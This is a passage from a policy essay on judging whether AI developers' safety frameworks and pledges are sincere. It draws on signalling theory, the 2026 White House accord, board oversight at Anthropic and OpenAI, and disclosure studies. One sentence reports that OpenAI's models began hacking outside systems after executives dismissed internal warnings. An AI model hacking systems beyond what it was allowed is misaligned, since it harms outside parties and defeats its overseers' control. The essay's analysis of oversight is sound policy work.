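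Several company leaders moved towards outside evaluation in September 2026. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed giving evaluators "employee-like access" to check whether companies keep their safety commitments. OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require developers to embed outside evaluators. Elon Musk suggested that rivals test each other's models. Rivals would be eager to find faults and might exaggerate them.

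These proposals are weaker signals than admitting evaluators. A developer risks little by supporting a bill that may not pass, and a law would burden its competitors as well. If the bill passed, everyone would have to admit evaluators, so doing so would no longer show willingness, but the public would learn more from what the evaluators found. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy group, told Rubio-Licht that evaluations could become a "checkbox exercise" unless companies also had to fix the faults found. An honest company can therefore give a good signal of its sincerity by admitting evaluators and still not become much safer.

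Accepting legal liability fits Spence's condition. A careless developer should expect to pay more often than a careful one, so the same promise costs it more. The signal is weaker for disasters so large that the developer would go bankrupt before paying, and an overconfident developer might accept liability as readily as a competent one. Liability is also a signal only if the developer accepts it voluntarily, which excludes lawsuits such as the class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in that Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A voluntary version might be a contract to compensate anyone a model injures, without requiring them to prove negligence.

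### Whether a signal lasts

A signal can be honest when a company sends it and misleading two years later. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discuss this problem for states. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they sort costly signals into four kinds. All four have rough equivalents among AI developers:

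- Sunk costs come up front and are gone for good, like the money a developer spends on a secure data centre.
- Installment costs continue over time, like the salaries of a safety team.
- Reducible costs also come up front, but the sender can earn some of them back later. A developer might do this by selling a safety tool that it built for itself.
- A sender that ties its hands pays only if it breaks its word, as with a penalty clause.

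Patell and Guest then describe two difficulties. One is the power shift problem, in which a state becomes so much stronger that its past restraint is a poor guide to what it will do next. An aggressive state could behave well until it had the advantage and then break its promise. Similarly, a developer that holds back a minor product may not hold back a model that could put it years ahead of its rivals. Sunk costs are little help because the developer may stand to gain far more than it has already spent. Tying hands works better in principle, but the penalty must exceed what the developer would gain by breaking its promise when that moment comes.

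Formal models of signalling usually assume that a sender's intentions stay the same. The type shift problem is that intentions change, for example when a government gets a new leader or its current leader reconsiders. Companies change in the same ways, and selling shares to the public brings in owners who never made the original promise. A legislator therefore has more reason to rely on signals that a company must keep renewing, such as continued access for evaluators, than on a sacrifice it made once.

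Signals can still be useful despite these two difficulties. Patell and Guest point out that rivals are uncertain about what AI will make possible and what America intends, so modest reassurance may be enough to prevent a war. They also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which make the feared act difficult or impossible. A developer could do something similar by giving an outside body the power to block its releases. Legislators would then have less need to know whether the developer was sincere.

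### The White House commitment of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed a short document that Duball calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses its other name, the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and lists its provisions for companies that train and deploy the most capable models. These companies should have internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and keep it from hacking other systems, a team that checks whether those controls work, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

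Trump called the voluntary AI safety agreement "morally binding". The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the document lists no consequences for a company that ignores it. NPR reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had promised to.

The signatures carry very little information. Signing had almost no downside, and refusing a president in front of the cameras might have done a company considerable harm, so sincere and insincere companies had the same reason to sign. The signers included Amodei, the best-known advocate of slowing development, who according to Basu called the pact only "a start". They also included companies that had shown much less interest in slowing down. David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility", but the document created no new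 legal responsibilities for them.

The commitment became easier to check in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire their auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, 2027. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same date, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

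From January, outsiders can ask each company to name its auditor, and a company without one will have visibly missed a deadline. But a company whose board committee doesn't meet can still say it aimed to. Stan notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

We will probably learn more from the company's contracts with its auditors than from its hiring. An insincere company would want an auditor that sees little, publishes nothing and depends on it for future work. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, and calls the gap a giant loophole. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair. Representative Ro Khanna wants the auditors to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders, according to The News International. A company that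 volunteered for this arrangement would be sending a costly signal.

The agreement may be useful even if it reveals nothing about the companies' motives. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees it as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. If several of them would take more care if the others did too, even messages that require no sacrifice to send could help them coordinate, because none of them would gain by misleading the rest. This depends on how many companies have that preference, which we can't learn from the signatures.

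### What ordinary conduct reveals

Companies also send signals unintentionally. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that any visible action by an AI developer can carry information about its ethics, including what it chooses not to say. A statement of commitment carries such information only if companies that make these statements reliably behave better than those that don't.

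In a simple game, a sender sees whether a coin landed heads or tails and chooses one of two messages, and a receiver guesses the result. At first the messages mean nothing. If both players gain from a correct guess, they gradually settle on a code, either by reasoning or because pairs that communicate well do better and others copy them. "We are committed to safety" similarly gets its meaning from how the companies that say it go on to act. If careless companies say it as often as careful ones, it no longer indicates how a company will act.

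Rosenstock asks how hard each signal is to fake, and distinguishes deliberately designed signals from natural by-products of development. By-products are harder to fake because a company produces them for other reasons. It has to decide who can stop a launch, how many people test a model and which department the safety staff belong to, and making these decisions for show would disrupt its business. The fakers that Crilly and colleagues studied had put their social responsibility staff in communications or corporate relations, which outsiders could have learned from an organization chart.

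On the day of the White House signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Duball writes that the newspaper had seen company emails in which executives called for faster testing. If the report is accurate, those emails are much better evidence of OpenAI's priorities at the time than its president's signature, because the executives were trying to get work done and presumably did not expect the public to read them.

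But this argument is conceptual, and Rosenstock offers no data on which kinds of conduct predict a developer's later behaviour. Ordinary conduct can be ambiguous. A company may have a small safety team because it neglects safety or because it has spread safety work across all its engineers. By-products also lose their advantage once people start to score them, a problem Rosenstock calls gamification. If investors began to count safety staff, companies could give more people the title. Rosenstock also warns against treating every misleading signal as a lie, since a company may not have intended its conduct to mean anything.

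### Reputation and the law

A defender could object that safety frameworks were never pure cheap talk. Developers deal with the same customers, regulators and employees year after year, and anyone who catches a developer lying will trust it less. Consumer protection and securities laws also punish some false statements.

The chance of detection matters as well as the penalty. If a false promise gains a company $100 million and exposure would cost it $500 million, lying is profitable on average when the chance of exposure is below one in five. The chance might be higher than that for a promise to give outside experts two weeks for testing before every release, because the experts would know if they had only three days. It would be lower for a promise of "extensive external testing", since almost any amount of testing could fit that description. The expected cost is even lower for a conditional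 promise whose condition may never be met.

Breaking a promise also damages a reputation only if the audience minds. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Customers may be just as forgiving if a broken promise gets them a better model three months early. The News International cites a Reuters/Ipsos survey in which three-quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent major harm. People who already expect little from these companies may not be very disappointed when one breaks a promise.

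The losses from an accident may also fall on someone else. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and other companies that build products on it. For simplicity, the paper assumes that only the companies building the products lose reputation or pay penalties after an accident, so the accident would hurt the provider only through its sales. The lawsuit against OpenAI suggests that providers can't count on other companies bearing these losses.

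The law has a clearer but uneven effect. American courts tend to dismiss general optimism as "puffery" and to take specific false statements of fact more seriously, so a company takes a greater legal risk by falsely saying "We tested this model for two weeks" than by falsely saying "safety is our highest priority". California's transparency law also forbids large developers to make materially false statements about whether they follow their frameworks, but the maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the money at stake in a major product launch. Legal risk makes specific promises more believable but probably also less common, because it gives even a sincere company's lawyers a reason to remove them.

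The objection is right about parts of a framework, so outsiders have reason to judge the document sentence by sentence. Specific claims about what the company has already done deserve the most weight because someone could prove them false, while statements of general intention deserve very little.

If a company sells shares to the public, readers can also check its safety promises against its prospectus. Unsupported claims carry a greater legal risk in a prospectus than in a blog post or a voluntary framework, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to remove them. Admissions of danger in a prospectus are weak evidence of sincerity, because warning investors protects the company. Safety promises are more informative. If a developer promises in its framework to halt development under some condition, but states in its prospectus only that it may consider doing so, readers should believe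 the prospectus.

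## Studies that compare adopted policies with company records

Checking a safety framework against a prospectus compares a promise with a more reliable record. The management researchers James Westphal and Edward Zajac did this kind of comparison in three studies of hundreds of large American companies. They used filings and financial databases to find out how much the companies had used policies they had announced to shareholders, so they didn't need to interview executives or guess at their motives.

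### Incentive plans that paid nothing

Between the early 1970s and the early 1990s, many large companies adopted long-term incentive plans, which reward executives if the company meets profit targets over three to six years. Shareholders wanted pay to depend on results, but chief executives had reason to prefer a more certain income. A company could please both by adopting a plan and never granting anything under it.

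*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994) studied 570 of the largest US companies over two decades and found that a substantial number made little or no use of the plans they adopted. This was more common among late adopters and at companies with powerful chief executives or poor earlier performance. Westphal and Zajac later reported that 54 per cent of the plans resulted in no share grants. That figure leaves out plans with trivially small grants, so the proportion of mostly symbolic plans was probably higher.

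### How investors reacted to unused plans

Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, asked whether companies gained anything from such plans. Companies in their sample of 408 adopted 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991 but made no grants under 102 of them.

The researchers measured investors' reactions by calculating how much more each company's shares rose than those of companies with similar risk. Over the two days up to the mailing of the announcement, this extra return averaged 1.85 per cent for plans that companies used and 2.13 per cent for plans they didn't, so investors rewarded both about equally.

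The stated justification mattered more. About half the announcements claimed the plan would align managers' interests with shareholders'. Unused plans with this justification earned an extra 2.83 per cent, against 1.37 per cent for those without it. Earlier work by the same researchers had found that the justification didn't reflect any difference in the plans.

Some of the published averages are inconsistent with each other. Over a 31-day period, for example, the average for all used plans is 0.86 per cent, but the averages for its two subgroups imply about 1.4 per cent. The exact sizes are therefore less reliable than the general pattern, which appears in every period the researchers tried.

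Every company that used its plan announced the first grants in the same document as the plan, so investors could have noticed when grants were missing. But they wouldn't have known at the time that a plan without immediate grants would never have any. An investor who suspected this might still have bought the shares, expecting the plan to impress others.

A favourable market reaction is therefore poor evidence that an AI developer is sincere. If Anthropic's shares rise after it publishes a stricter framework, we learn only that investors like the announcement, not whether Anthropic will follow the framework.

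Unused plans also seem to have protected chief executives from reform. Shareholder groups wanted companies to appoint more outside directors and to stop letting the chief executive chair the board that is supposed to supervise him. The study's estimates imply that a company with an unused plan had about 56 per cent lower odds of separating the two jobs in a given year than a company that had adopted no plan. Companies with unused plans also tended to increase their proportion of outside directors by less. Both effects were stronger when the company had given the shareholder-friendly justification.

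A chief executive who dominates the board could be responsible for both the unused plan and the lack of reform. The researchers adjusted for the board's earlier independence, which weakens this explanation but doesn't rule it out. If the effect is real, an empty policy can do harm by making a better one seem unnecessary. A voluntary safety framework might similarly reduce the pressure for a law or for evaluators who can publish their findings. One could check legislative records to see whether lawmakers who drop or weaken a bill cite the companies' own commitments as the reason.

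### Share buybacks

A buyback programme authorizes a company to buy a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders and suggests that managers think the shares are worth having. The programme sets no deadline for buying, so managers can announce it, gain approval and keep the cash for expansion.

Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, followed 412 companies that adopted 544 share buyback programmes between September 1986 and December 1990. For each of the five years after adoption, they divided the number of shares the company bought by the number it could have bought under the programme that year. The ratio averaged 0.09.

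Researchers can measure the use of a buyback programme only at companies that have adopted one, and these companies may not be typical. If powerful chief executives are especially keen to announce buybacks, for example, a pattern among adopters might not hold for large companies generally. To address this, the study used a two-stage Heckman selection model. The first stage used 2,652 firm-years (a firm-year is one company observed for one year) to estimate how likely each company was to adopt a programme. The second predicted how much of its programme each adopter used, with a term from the first stage added to correct for which companies had adopted one.

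This correction works best when some variable affects adoption but not use. The first stage included two candidates: the time between a company's earlier programmes and the number it had adopted in the previous ten years. Both are probably related to use, since a company that constantly announces programmes may rarely complete them. The correction is better than ignoring the problem, but it doesn't remove it.

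The researchers measured the chief executive's power over the board with an index of four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the average director
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive took office
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned, since owners have votes and a reason to use them

Companies with more powerful chief executives used less of their programmes. The effect was statistically significant but small. A one-point rise on the power index, about one standard deviation, was associated with a fall of 0.4 percentage points in yearly use, which averaged 9 per cent.

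Companies that share a director can also learn from each other what they can get away with. A company's yearly use of its programme was about 2 percentage points lower if its connected companies had bought none of the shares in their programmes than if they had bought all of them. The gap was larger if the company had a powerful chief executive. The effect was similar for companies connected only through the board of the same bank or other financial institution.

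Companies that had left an earlier incentive plan unused later carried out less of their buyback programmes. Past failure to complete buybacks was a less reliable predictor, and the researchers suggest that some companies avoid repeating the same trick in case people notice.

Not buying shares is weaker evidence of insincerity than it may appear, because a programme only gives a company permission to buy. An honest board might hold back because the share price has risen or because it needs the cash for a lawsuit. Westphal and Zajac reply that such events are mostly random and so shouldn't produce a pattern linked to chief executives' power. That is a good reason to treat the pattern across companies as evidence of insincerity, but it doesn't show that a particular company with an unfinished programme was pretending.

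### What the method needs

These studies worked because companies recorded, in the same units, both what they adopted and what they did. A plan set a number of shares, and the company then granted or bought some fraction of that number. Hundreds of companies adopted such plans, and their chief executives varied in power.

AI developers meet only the first of these requirements. Their frameworks are mostly public and dated, but no public record shows how they use them. System cards cover only what a developer chose to report, whereas researchers could also use proxy statements and buyback databases to identify companies that had done nothing. A similar record for AI would require each developer to state, for every release, what its framework required, what its staff did and when. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire auditors, who could publish such a record if their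 contracts allow it.

AI safety policies are also harder to compare with each other than share purchases are. One company's programme to buy a million shares is much like another's, but OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk and xAI's list of procedures it "may utilize" have no common unit. A fair comparison would use a few numerical promises that several developers make, such as days of access for outside testers or months between evaluations. This would leave out much of what matters in a framework, including the quality of the tests.

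The shortage of companies is harder to fix. METR counted twelve developers with frameworks at the end of 2025. In the buyback data, the correlation between a chief executive's power and use of the programme was −0.22. A researcher would need about 160 independent companies to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size. With twelve, the chance is about 10 per cent, so failing to find a correlation would be almost no evidence against one. Counting each model release separately would add observations, but releases by the same company under the same chief executive aren't independent.

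The selection model also fails, because it needs companies that could have adopted the policy but didn't, and almost every leading developer now has a framework. Timing is also a problem, because a company can buy its own shares on any trading day, whereas an if-then commitment may not require action for years.

The Seoul pledge is probably the closest thing in AI to a Westphal and Zajac dataset. Anyone can check whether the twenty signatories published a framework by the February 2025 deadline, and at most twelve had done so by December 2025. This is a clean measure of whether companies kept their promise to publish, but not of whether they follow what they published.

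### Who can overrule the chief executive

The predictors are more useful than the statistics because an outsider can look them up for a single company. But the predictor that gets the most attention, the chief executive's power, needs to be interpreted in light of what the executive wants. Westphal and Zajac expected powerful chief executives to leave buybacks unfinished because buybacks took away cash that the executives wanted to control. Independent directors were supposed to represent shareholders, who wanted the cash.

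Shareholders may lose money when an AI developer delays a release for safety. A board of independent directors with large stockholdings would count as a strong check in the buyback study, but it might press a cautious chief executive to release a model sooner. Dario Amodei has argued publicly for slowing development, and if he means it, his power could protect Anthropic's framework from investors. The framework would then also depend on him staying committed to it. So for AI developers, we should code whether someone who doesn't profit from a release can stop it.

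At Anthropic, that role would have to fall to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stokel-Walker explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that the trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, and appoints and removes four of the seven directors. The founders hold 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and control the other three seats.

Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced in April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority of the board. By October, one of the trust's seats was vacant, which left its appointees with three of the six occupied seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive could break a tie under the charter in force that month. The trust could therefore have lost its majority in practice by being slow to fill a seat.

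The trust's power has other limits. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the trust's choice for one designated seat and send the decision to a vote of employees. The trust agreement isn't public, so outsiders don't know the terms on which shareholders might dissolve the trust. Appointing directors also may not be enough to stop a launch. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on questions like whether to release a dangerous model.

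On paper, OpenAI has a more direct check. A nonprofit foundation appoints and removes every director of the commercial company. Stokel-Walker describes a memorandum with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Ordinarily, though, the chief executive or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board, although the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not.

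| What to code | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | Trust appoints four of seven; founders control three seats | Foundation appoints all of them |
| Who can halt a single release | No explicit rule known outside the company | Foundation's safety committee |
| Stake of the overseers | Trustees have no financial stake | Many foundation directors also sit on the commercial board |
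| Who chose the overseers | Founders helped select the first trustees, who choose their successors | Most of the board that dismissed the chief executive in 2023 left soon afterwards |

The events behind the last entry show why legal powers aren't enough. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Employees revolted, investors objected, and he returned within days. An outside review found that the board had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not over safety, so the episode tested the board's ability to overrule the chief executive rather than the safety framework, and the board was unable to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that former directors have since testified that Altman misled them. A committee can't halt a release over a danger it doesn't know about, so someone coding these boards should record whether safety staff report directly to the overseers.

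Most of the original index would be useless here. At a company still run by a founder, nearly every director arrived after the chief executive and has served for less time, so measures based on directors' arrival and tenure can't distinguish one such company from another. Checking who chairs the board is also misleading. Anthropic would get credit for separating the roles of chair and chief executive, but its chair is Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the chief executive's sister.

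A simple replacement would be a four-step scale:

- A developer scores 0 if the chief executive controls the votes that elect the board.
- It scores 1 if other people can replace the chief executive but have no specific power over releases.
- It scores 2 if a named body outside management can halt a release.
- It scores 3 if that body has done so against the chief executive's wishes and kept its position afterwards.

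Meta would score 0, because Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes through his special shares. OpenAI would score 2. Anthropic is harder to score, but 1 seems fair as long as the trust can fill its board seats. For Google DeepMind, a coder would have to look at its parent, Alphabet, because the people who run a subsidiary don't make the final decisions.

These scores describe what overseers could do, so we should revise them when we learn what overseers have done. For example, OpenAI decided to halt a model's rollout in September 2026. If the committee ordered the halt over management's objections, OpenAI would deserve a 3. If Altman decided on it himself, the halt is evidence about his priorities but little evidence about the committee.

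Ownership by large investors is also worth coding. Companies with more stock held by pension funds and other institutions completed less of their buybacks, even though these investors had pushed hardest for better governance. Westphal and Zajac suggest that such investors find it difficult to sell large holdings and are easily satisfied by formal signs of good conduct. We should therefore be slow to assume that Anthropic's new institutional shareholders will make it keep its safety promises.

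### Past promises and shared directors

A researcher could code prior decoupling by listing a developer's earlier promises that included a date or number and calculating the fraction it kept. The list should include promises on subjects other than the framework, because unused incentive plans predicted unfinished buybacks better than earlier buybacks did. xAI's overdue update to its draft framework, for example, would count as a late delivery rather than a broken promise. Coders should set such rules before they look at the results, or they will be tempted to be stricter with companies they distrust.

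Ties between developers are the hardest predictor to transfer. American antitrust law restricts competitors from sharing directors, so we should expect few direct links between the boards of rival AI companies. Links to other industries are easy to find. Anthropic's board, for example, includes Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix. A researcher who followed the buyback study would rate how well the companies where these directors serve have kept their own voluntary commitments, then average the ratings.

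It isn't clear how much this would reveal about AI. Directors in the 1980s could copy an unused buyback programme almost exactly, but a drug company's record on its public pledges is only loosely related to testing a model for dangerous abilities. Safety practices probably spread between AI developers more through researchers who change jobs than through directors, and those moves could be traced from public career histories. Shared directors or staff wouldn't prove that one company learned from another to adopt policies it doesn't follow, since companies may choose people who already share their habits.

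## Text analysis of vague and selective disclosure

Westphal and Zajac could count the shares that companies bought. Researchers who study climate pledges often have no such record, because nobody can yet check a promise about emissions in 2050. Instead, they look for signs of insincerity in the text of thousands of annual reports. A company may make promises too vague to break, or publish its flattering figures and leave out the bad ones. Researchers could look for either habit in AI developers' published frameworks.

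### How ClimateBERT classifies promises

ClimateBERT is a language model that finance and computing researchers trained to classify text about climate change. Keyword searches do this badly because companies write about the subject in many ways.

The researchers started with a small general-purpose model trained on ordinary web pages. They trained it further on about two million paragraphs from climate news, scientific abstracts and company reports to teach it their vocabulary. People then labelled example passages, and the model learned to predict the labels.

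The finished model first picks out the paragraphs of an annual report that are about climate, then narrows these to the ones in which the company describes a commitment or an action, and finally separates specific commitments from non-specific ones. "We are determined to play our part in the low-carbon transition" would be non-specific. "We will cut our factories' emissions by 40 per cent between 2020 and 2030" would be specific, because it gives a number that someone could later compare with the result.

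The cheap-talk index is the share of commitments that are imprecise:

cheap-talk index = non-specific climate commitments ÷ all climate commitments

A report with 40 commitments, 26 of them non-specific, scores 0.65. A company that makes no commitments has no score. The index is narrower than economists' concept of cheap talk, which also covers specific promises.

### Companies that backed a disclosure standard

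In 2017 the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) recommended that companies tell investors about their governance, risk management, strategy, and metrics and targets for climate risk. Investors particularly need the strategy and the figures, which help them estimate how much a company could lose. More than 2,000 companies and associations endorsed the recommendations within a few years.

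In *Cheap talk and cherry-picking*, Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2022) tested whether companies disclosed more about climate risk after endorsing the recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD). They trained ClimateBERT on more than 17,000 labelled sentences about climate risk and applied it to six years of annual reports from over 800 TCFD supporters. By 2020, disclosure had risen by only about 1.9 percentage points. Most of the increase was in governance and risk management, while disclosure of strategy, metrics and targets remained scarce outside energy and utilities. They concluded that the companies' support was "mostly cheap talk" and that the companies had chosen to report on the least revealing categories.

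This is good evidence that endorsing the standard changed little, but the method measures how much companies wrote, so a company that replaced three rambling pages with one useful table could appear to have got worse. The task force's own assessment, which Bingler and colleagues cite, found a rise of 6.0 percentage points, though it also covered companies that hadn't endorsed the standard and used yes-or-no questions.

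Disclosure was much fuller in France, especially on strategy and figures. France had required detailed climate reporting from large financial institutions since 2016. One country isn't enough to establish that the law caused the difference, but the contrast gives some reason to think the missing information could have been produced.

### What lowered the index

*How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives, corporate emissions* (Bingler, Kraus and colleagues, 2024) applied the index to 14,584 annual reports from 2010 to 2020, issued by about 1,500 large companies in the MSCI World stock index. In a summary for investors, Bingler and colleagues report that climate commitments increased by nearly 20 per cent over the decade, while the ratio of vague to specific commitments rose by almost 80 per cent.

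Bingler and colleagues compared three initiatives. Climate Action 100+ is a coalition of investors that presses selected companies to act. In preliminary figures, the companies it targeted scored about 4 to 6 percentage points lower on the index than otherwise similar companies. Companies that supported the TCFD scored roughly 3 to 8 points higher. Companies that had joined the Science Based Targets initiative, in which an outside body checks emissions targets, were no clearer than the rest.

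The engagement finding is the firmest of the three because it also holds when the researchers look only at 2017 to 2020 and when they compare the index with the previous year's engagement. The TCFD result is weaker and loses statistical significance in some of the calculations for those years. Investors didn't choose their targets at random, though. A large polluter may attract journalists and regulators as well as Climate Action 100+, and any of them could be the reason it writes more carefully.

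The Seoul commitments resemble the TCFD. If the climate results carry over to AI, we should expect more from outsiders who repeatedly ask one developer for a specific missing number than from another joint pledge. But unlike the investors in Climate Action 100+, an evaluator such as METR can't vote against a company's directors.

### Whether vague companies behave worse

An index of wording helps detect insincerity only if it predicts something other than wording, so Bingler and colleagues compared it with emissions. From 2017 to 2020, companies with more cheap talk had faster growth in total emissions, which include those of suppliers and customers. The link was less consistent for emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it bought. Over the full period from 2010 to 2020, they found no clear link with either measure of emissions.

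The index was also higher at companies with more bad environmental news, and companies with a high score one year tended to have more bad news the next. Companies may write vaguely to repair their reputations, or vague plans may be a sign of poor management that later causes trouble. The data can't show whether one or both of these explanations are true.

So the index has a weak and recent connection with conduct. A high score is a reasonable basis for deciding which companies to investigate first, but not for calling any particular company insincere.

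### Publishing the harmless figures

A company can be specific and still mislead through selective disclosure, which means publishing favourable facts and withholding unfavourable ones. *Scrutiny, Norms, and Selective Disclosure* (Marquis, Toffel and Zhou, 2016) measured this practice at 4,750 public companies in 45 countries between 2004 and 2007.

They used data from Trucost, a firm that estimates the environmental damage companies do. Trucost works out which pollutants and resources matter for each company from the industries it operates in. It estimates the tonnage of each from the company's revenue, and multiplies that by a cost to society, such as $31 for a ton of greenhouse gas. Researchers can then calculate two ratios:

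- The absolute disclosure ratio is the share of relevant indicators for which the company publishes figures.
- The weighted disclosure ratio is the share of its estimated damage that those published indicators account for.

Selective disclosure is the first ratio minus the second. In an earlier version of the paper, Marquis and Toffel give the example of a railway with 27 relevant pollutants. It publishes figures for 22 of them, so its absolute ratio is 0.81 and it looks very open. But those 22 cause only 51 per cent of its damage, and the five it left out cause the rest, so its selective disclosure score is 0.81 − 0.51 = 0.30.

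Marquis, Toffel and Zhou found that the worst polluters disclosed less selectively than cleaner companies. They attribute this to scrutiny, since campaigners and regulators watch notorious polluters closely and are likely to notice omissions. In *The globalization of corporate environmental disclosure*, a summary of the study, Marquis and colleagues report that the pattern was stronger in countries with many environmental groups or strong civil liberties, and among companies that listed their shares abroad. However, Trucost's estimates depend heavily on a company's size and industries, so a "worse" company may only be in a dirtier business.

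The same subtraction would work for the dangerous-capability tests that AI developers report in system cards. Suppose a developer runs ten tests and publishes seven, and experts judge that those seven cover 40 per cent of the danger. The score is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, the same as the railway's.

AI has no equivalent of Trucost. Outsiders can list a railway's likely pollutants without the company's help, but often only the developer knows which tests it ran on a model. Experts would also disagree about how much weight to give each test. A cruder version is possible now. For each new model, one could check whether the system card gives a result for each capability threshold in the developer's own framework, counting the more dangerous thresholds more heavily.

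Anyone who tries this should also report the absolute ratio, because a company that publishes nothing scores 0 − 0 = 0, the same as one that publishes everything. Marquis and Toffel got nearly the same results when they repeated their analysis without the silent companies, but among a dozen AI developers one silent company could distort the comparison. Scrutiny may also be a weaker deterrent in AI, because campaigners can't object to the omission of a test they have never heard of.

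### Scoring twelve safety frameworks

The closest AI counterpart to these studies relies on human readers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria. The team, who work or worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance.

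Each developer received a score from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion. A framework that never mentions the subject gets 0, partial treatment with few details gets 25, and thorough treatment with minor gaps gets 75. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed all the scores. The researchers published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

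Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, for version 2.2 of its policy, followed by OpenAI with 33. Google DeepMind scored 20 and xAI 16, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18. The scores are low partly because the researchers chose a standard that older industries took decades to reach. A hypothetical developer that copied the best existing answer to every criterion would score 54 per cent, which is a fairer benchmark.

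The most useful numbers were often missing, as in the climate reports. Every developer scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for defining this may not exist yet, whereas developers could already adopt board committees and internal audits from other industries. A missing audit function is therefore better evidence of reluctance than a missing risk estimate.

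Two developers revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some commitments without a clear explanation. In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards. In the August version, it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind replaced a promise that its safety arguments "will be updated" with one that they "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also removed the names of three internal councils and cut a numerical example (a doubling of the pace of progress) from its threshold for AI research.

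Stelling and colleagues caution that a developer may have learned that its original commitment was badly designed, or may have shortened the text while continuing the practice. They recommend that developers publish a list of changes with reasons, as Anthropic did for version 3.0.

They also acknowledge the limits of their method. A developer with good internal practices and a short document will score too low, and one that writes well but doesn't follow through will score too high. They write that "without independent auditing, external parties cannot distinguish between these cases." They also measured whether a framework describes a process, without judging whether the process is any good, so a developer could get full credit for a clear capability threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model.

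SaferAI's ranking shows how much the choice of evidence matters. Meta scored 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. On AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers things such as published safety research, Google DeepMind scored 20 per cent and Meta 5. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that finished third in its ranking. The researchers disclose this, and it needn't mean that they were biased, because people who know the criteria will naturally help a company write a document that meets them.

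### Coding five clauses from two versions

Total scores may not show what happened to a particular promise, so it helps to compare matching clauses. The table below compares clauses from versions 2.2 (2025) and 3.0 (2026) of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A clause is specific if Anthropic says it will do something and gives a number, date or named standard to measure it by. The condition is what must happen before the promise applies. The last column gives the person with the least access who could still check whether Anthropic kept the promise.

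| Subject | Version | What Anthropic wrote | Specific? | Condition | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 2.2 | Will pause training until the required security is in place | Yes | Model in training matches one that needs the higher security standard | Auditor |
| | 3.0 | Will delay development and deployment "as needed" | No | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can show strong safety | Nobody with confidence |
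| Security | 2.2 | Expects to need roughly 5–10% of employees on security | No | Model needs the higher security standard | Auditor |
| | 3.0 | Will keep protections at least as robust as its current ones | Yes | Model could help novices make chemical or biological weapons | Auditor |
| Public reports | 2.2 | Anticipates updates at least every 6–12 months | No | None | Any reader |
| | 3.0 | Will publish a risk report every 3–6 months | Yes | None | Any reader |
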